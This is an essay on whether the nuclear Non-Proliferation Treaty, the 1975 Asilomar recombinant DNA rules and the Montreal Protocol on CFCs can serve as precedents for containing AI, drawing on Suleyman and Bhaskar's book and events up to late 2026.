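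Craig and Ruzicka (2013), in *The Nonproliferation Complex*, make a harsher version of this criticism. The treaty would have expired in 1995 without renewal, so the states without nuclear weapons could have demanded disarmament in return for renewing it. Instead, they agreed to extend it indefinitely, without a vote. Craig and Ruzicka blame this partly on a network of institutes and charities whose funding depended on the treaty. They also argue that non-proliferation later became a standing justification for war, above all in Iraq in 2003.

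They also report the political scientist Joseph Nye's answer that both alternatives to an unequal order, more nuclear states or total disarmament, would have made nuclear war more likely. Nye attached conditions, including that the nuclear powers rely less on the weapons. The number of warheads in the world kept growing for sixteen years after the treaty took effect, to about 70,000 in 1986, and has since fallen to about 12,000. Despite this large cut, none of the treaty's five recognized nuclear powers has come close to disarming. Craig and Ruzicka's complaint about the broken bargain is stronger than their claim about funding, which concerns why people defended the treaty and doesn't show whether they were right.

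### The treaty in late 2026

Members hold a conference about every five years to review the treaty. The latest, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 and was the third in a row to fail to agree on a text. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

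Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional dispute also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such disputes. A failed conference does not change anyone's legal obligations, and the treaty survived a similar failure as early as 1980. Still, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that in November the members were divided over all three parts of the original bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

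Iran is the harder test of the treaty. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent shortly before the first attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025. That stockpile contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount that inspectors aim to detect if it goes missing. Two nuclear-armed states bombed Iran although it had stayed in the treaty and admitted inspectors, at least to its declared sites, whereas North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked. Other governments will almost certainly notice the difference in treatment, even though the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.

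American allies have begun to discuss having their own nuclear weapons. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans favoured their country having a nuclear arsenal, and in March of that year Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should look at options involving nuclear weapons. These discussions are far from a weapons programme, but if Gavin is right that American protection did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, doubts about that protection threaten the treaty more than a failed conference does. The Quincy Institute, a think tank in Washington, thinks that non-proliferation stalls when the great powers stop cooperating. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

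### From uranium to computer chips

The difficulty of obtaining fissile material held back the spread of nuclear weapons, but AI has only a partial equivalent. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy or its developer can publish, and every copy works as well as the original, so inspectors could never account for copies the way they account for kilograms of plutonium.

Training a leading model is easier to monitor. It takes huge numbers of advanced chips, most of them made by the Taiwanese company TSMC with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The data centres are large enough to see from space. A treaty could therefore treat the training of new models much as the IAEA treats uranium enrichment. But the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen to a similar degree. Suleyman and Bhaskar report that Inflection AI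 matched the performance of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with a system one twenty-fifth the size.

Inspectors also benefit from a physical difference between civil and military material. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent. This difference lets the treaty promote reactors while forbidding bombs, so it controls the use of nuclear fission in general and stops the spread of one application. AI is omni-use, so no comparable line separates civil models from dangerous ones. AI also hasn't caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima, so governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

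In answer to the material problem, Suleyman and Bhaskar claim only that governments can slow the technology down for a while and in certain areas. Their evidence is the restrictions the United States placed on exports of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022. They want to use the time to test off switches, build defences, pass laws and form alliances. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues that the controls have failed and that the two countries need an agreement on AI safety, as The Wire China reports. Calling the controls a failure seems too strong if the aim was only delay, since China's best models were still some months behind America's in late 2026. But a few months is a short time to negotiate a treaty, and the US government has also wavered on the controls, deciding in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

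Besides delay, Suleyman calls for "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty", in a passage that Issues in Science and Technology quotes. He would begin with an international body that audits AI systems, and he accepts that there is "no path to technological safety without working with your adversaries". Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that any country or international body could detect dangerous AI projects and stop them. A treaty would also be only one of the measures needed. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) lists others that accompanied the nuclear treaty, including military alliances, early-warning systems, export controls and several arms-control agreements between Washington and Moscow.

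The two proposals conflict because the chip controls target China, the government whose signature matters most. According to the book, "America declared war on China" with the controls. The Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 with a large nuclear arsenal, which the treaty let it keep. If Hunt is right about why the treaty appealed to the great powers, China is more likely to sign an agreement that keeps the strongest AI away from third parties than one that keeps China behind.

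So far the United States and China have little more than an agreement to talk. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

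## The Asilomar conference and the Montreal Protocol

Suleyman and Bhaskar find more useful precedents in the Montreal Protocol and in the rules biologists agreed at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. According to extracts in Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, they don't count the protocol and similar efforts as "containment proper", since none stopped a general-purpose technology, but they see "important pointers for the future" in them. They are more enthusiastic about Asilomar, and want people to "return again and again to the spirit — and letter — of Asilomar".

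### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy the result as it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to warn him against putting such a hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and then postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

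Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a much easier method. They used an enzyme that cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends, joined two pieces of bacterial DNA that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA from bacteria or other viruses.

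Berg had no means of enforcing the moratorium, yet Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed it. But it lasted only about seven months, and few laboratories could do the work, so nobody gave up much by complying.

### The meeting and its rules

Berg also drew up the final guest list for the February 1975 meeting. The list included about 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, and 16 journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

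These biologists used "containment" to mean keeping organisms inside the laboratory. Suleyman uses the word much more broadly. In his sense, a technique used all over the world is uncontained even if every organism it produces stays in a laboratory. Laboratory containment also sometimes fails. In a passage that Principus reproduces, the book mentions a leaking pipe at Britain's Pirbright Institute that started a foot-and-mouth outbreak in 2007.

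Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, wanted to add "biological containment" to the air locks and safety cabinets by using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Others disliked the whole exercise. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions being proposed. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation, which in Fredrickson's view made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers spent that night writing a statement, and the next day only four or five participants voted against it, including Watson and Cohen.

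Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, give its central rule, that safeguards should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into four levels:

| Estimated risk | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
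| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying random pieces of mammal or bird DNA in bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could produce a severely dangerous organism | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weak strains |

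Scientists at the Asilomar conference wanted researchers to defer some experiments altogether because no existing laboratory was safe enough. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying the genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of a recombinant organism whose products might do harm. They expected to revise all the risk ratings, since nobody knew how likely the dangers were.

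The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued full guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains. Companies that funded their own research had less to fear from this penalty, and followed the guidelines voluntarily. Congress considered several bills and passed none, although Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977.

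The NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and that scientists had done millions of them without any documented harm to public health. They present the loosening as a response to evidence, but Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, a comparison of American and British policy from 1972 to 1982, attributes it partly to scientists' lobbying and commercial competition. On either account, the rules limited what people did with recombinant DNA for a few years, and nobody at Asilomar tried to stop the technique from spreading.

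### What the organisers left out

Historians and social scientists have mostly criticised the meeting for its narrow agenda. In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha point out that the organisers excluded ethics and deliberate misuse of the research. The participants also did not consider what would happen when companies deliberately released modified organisms. When genetically modified crops reached the market, people fought for years over the subjects missing from the agenda, such as patents, biodiversity and effects on farmers. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

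Sheldon Krimsky likewise argued in his history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the scientists kept control of the issue by defining it as one of laboratory hazards, which they were best qualified to judge. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's legacy is this habit of self-regulation, more than any particular rule.

Berg and Singer answer that they left ethics out deliberately, because time was short and applications such as the genetic engineering of human beings were still too speculative. That seems a reasonable defence, since a four-day meeting might have settled nothing if it had taken on every issue. The defence is less convincing when applied to money and weapons. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the meeting, that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco,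 had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Scientists who regulate themselves can also do very little about a government that is breaking a treaty, and Cobb adds that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme.

### Gene editing and the fiftieth anniversary

A reviewer for the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group concerned with the abuse of human genetic technologies, rejects the book's admiration for Asilomar. In *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future*, published in Biopolitical Times, the reviewer argues that the meeting "essentially jump-started the biotech industry" and made quite a few scientists rich. Suleyman and Bhaskar could accept this, since they also want the benefits of new technology. But it makes Asilomar an odd model for containment, because settled rules probably helped recombinant DNA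 to spread.

The reviewer also objects to what the book says about heritable gene editing, which changes embryos, eggs or sperm and so affects later generations. Suleyman and Bhaskar call national regulation "patchy" and think collaboration among scientists has been more effective. Their only evidence is a 2019 appeal in *Nature* in which eighteen people from seven countries called for a moratorium. This may be the "self-organized moratorium" on their list of exceptions, although the appeal was a call for a moratorium, not an agreement to observe one. They don't mention the international summits on heritable gene editing, or the reports by the World Health Organization and several scientific academies.

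Those omissions matter because scientists' restraint has a mixed record here. In November 2018, on the eve of the second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The third summit, in 2023, again opposed the practice. The book cites a study of 106 countries for its "patchy" verdict. That study, two of whose authors worked for the Center, found that 75 of the countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The law seems to restrain embryo editing more than Suleyman and Bhaskar acknowledge.

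In February 2025 some 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. They reached no single conclusion but produced 27 "entreaties", each needing the support of only a tenth of those attending. One condemns biological weapons, and others deal with AI in biology and with "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules against which people might have no defence. Cobb noticed that nobody debated the editing of human embryos. Civil society groups disputed the meeting's right to propose policy at all (GMWatch, *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025). The broader agenda and guest list made agreement much harder, which lends some support to Berg's defence.

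An example raised at a debriefing afterwards suggests that the methods of 1975 carry over poorly to software. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences, kept known human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had added the viruses back and posted the altered model online, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. It would have been far harder to restore one of Brenner's weakened bacteria to full strength.

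### How CFCs destroy ozone

The case against chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, dates from June 1974, a month before Berg's letter. Manufacturers used these compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon to cool refrigerators, propel aerosols, blow foam and clean circuit boards. CFCs don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that such stable gases would last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃):

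Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, and people get more skin cancer and cataracts where the ozone layer is thinner. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

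### How the treaty works

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic hole. They agreed only to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty defines a country's consumption by a simple sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A government could work this out from the records of its customs service and a few chemical companies, without keeping track of every refrigerator.

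In 1990 the members went further and agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Panels of scientists and engineers report to the members regularly, and the members can speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote. The new schedule then binds every member without ratification, which is required only when they add a chemical.

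Two further provisions gave countries reasons to join. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, stopped exporting to them in 1993, and also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Since 1991, a fund has paid developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Donors offered $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol, which has never been true of the nuclear treaty.

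### The results, and a case of cheating

According to the UN Environment Programme, the members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, compared with 1990 levels. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years and still leak from old foam and equipment. The treaty's scientific panel expected in its 2022 assessment that ozone would return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

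In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although no country had admitted to making any for years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who said they used it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

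Factories broke the ban for several years, but not for long enough to change the recovery dates much. Scientists caught them without going near a factory, because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and a few monitoring stations can detect extra emissions from across an ocean.

### Why governments kept to it

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes the Montreal Protocol's success mostly to its costs and benefits. He cites an American government estimate from the 1980s that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion. Such figures depend heavily on how one values lives far in the future, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimates were far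 off. The United States had the largest CFC industry, yet self-interest was enough reason for it to support the treaty.

Other governments could still have stayed out, benefited from the thicker ozone layer and taken over the CFC business that members gave up. Scott Barrett, an economist, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade measures removed this incentive. Each new member shrank the market outside the treaty, until staying out cost more than joining. The threat to restrict trade was also believable, because countries that had given up CFCs had good reason to keep out cheap imports. Members therefore rarely had to punish anyone.

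Both arguments depend on CFCs being cheap to replace, and in 1987 nobody could be sure they were. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, had shelved its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), argues that the limits came first and gave companies a reason to look for replacements, contrary to the common story that industry accepted the treaty because it already had them. Engineers from firms that used CFCs served on the treaty's technical panels, worked out how quickly each use could end, and took the answers back to their employers. In 1988, for example, AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made partly from orange peel.

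### Were CFCs a "highly specific" technology?

Suleyman and Bhaskar say that successes like this one concern "highly specific technologies". This is true of the chemicals, which were few and made by a small number of companies, but less true of their uses, which ranged from hairspray to electronics. By the stricter test of containment, the protocol did very well, since it almost ended production of CFCs, but refrigeration and air conditioning kept spreading to billions of people. Governments could ban the chemicals because hardly anyone had to give up the things they were used for.

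Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. This is an example of what the book calls a revenge effect. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons too.

Nitrous oxide is a better test of how much the substitutes mattered. It also destroys ozone, and for years its emissions have done more damage to the ozone layer than those of any other single gas. Most human emissions of it come from fertilised soil and manure. Farmers have no simple replacement for nitrogen, and the governments that signed the protocol have not used it to control nitrous oxide.

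AI looks more like nitrogen fertiliser than like CFCs. Because it is omni-use, a country that gave it up would also lose its benefits. Sunstein's calculations would therefore be much less favourable, and trade restrictions would have to outweigh a far greater temptation to stay outside an agreement. Parson's history gives some hope, because a firm limit can lead engineers to substitutes that nobody has yet looked for. They might find them for particular uses, such as a biology model that works without information about dangerous viruses. However, the user who altered Evo 2 undid that safeguard in less than a month.
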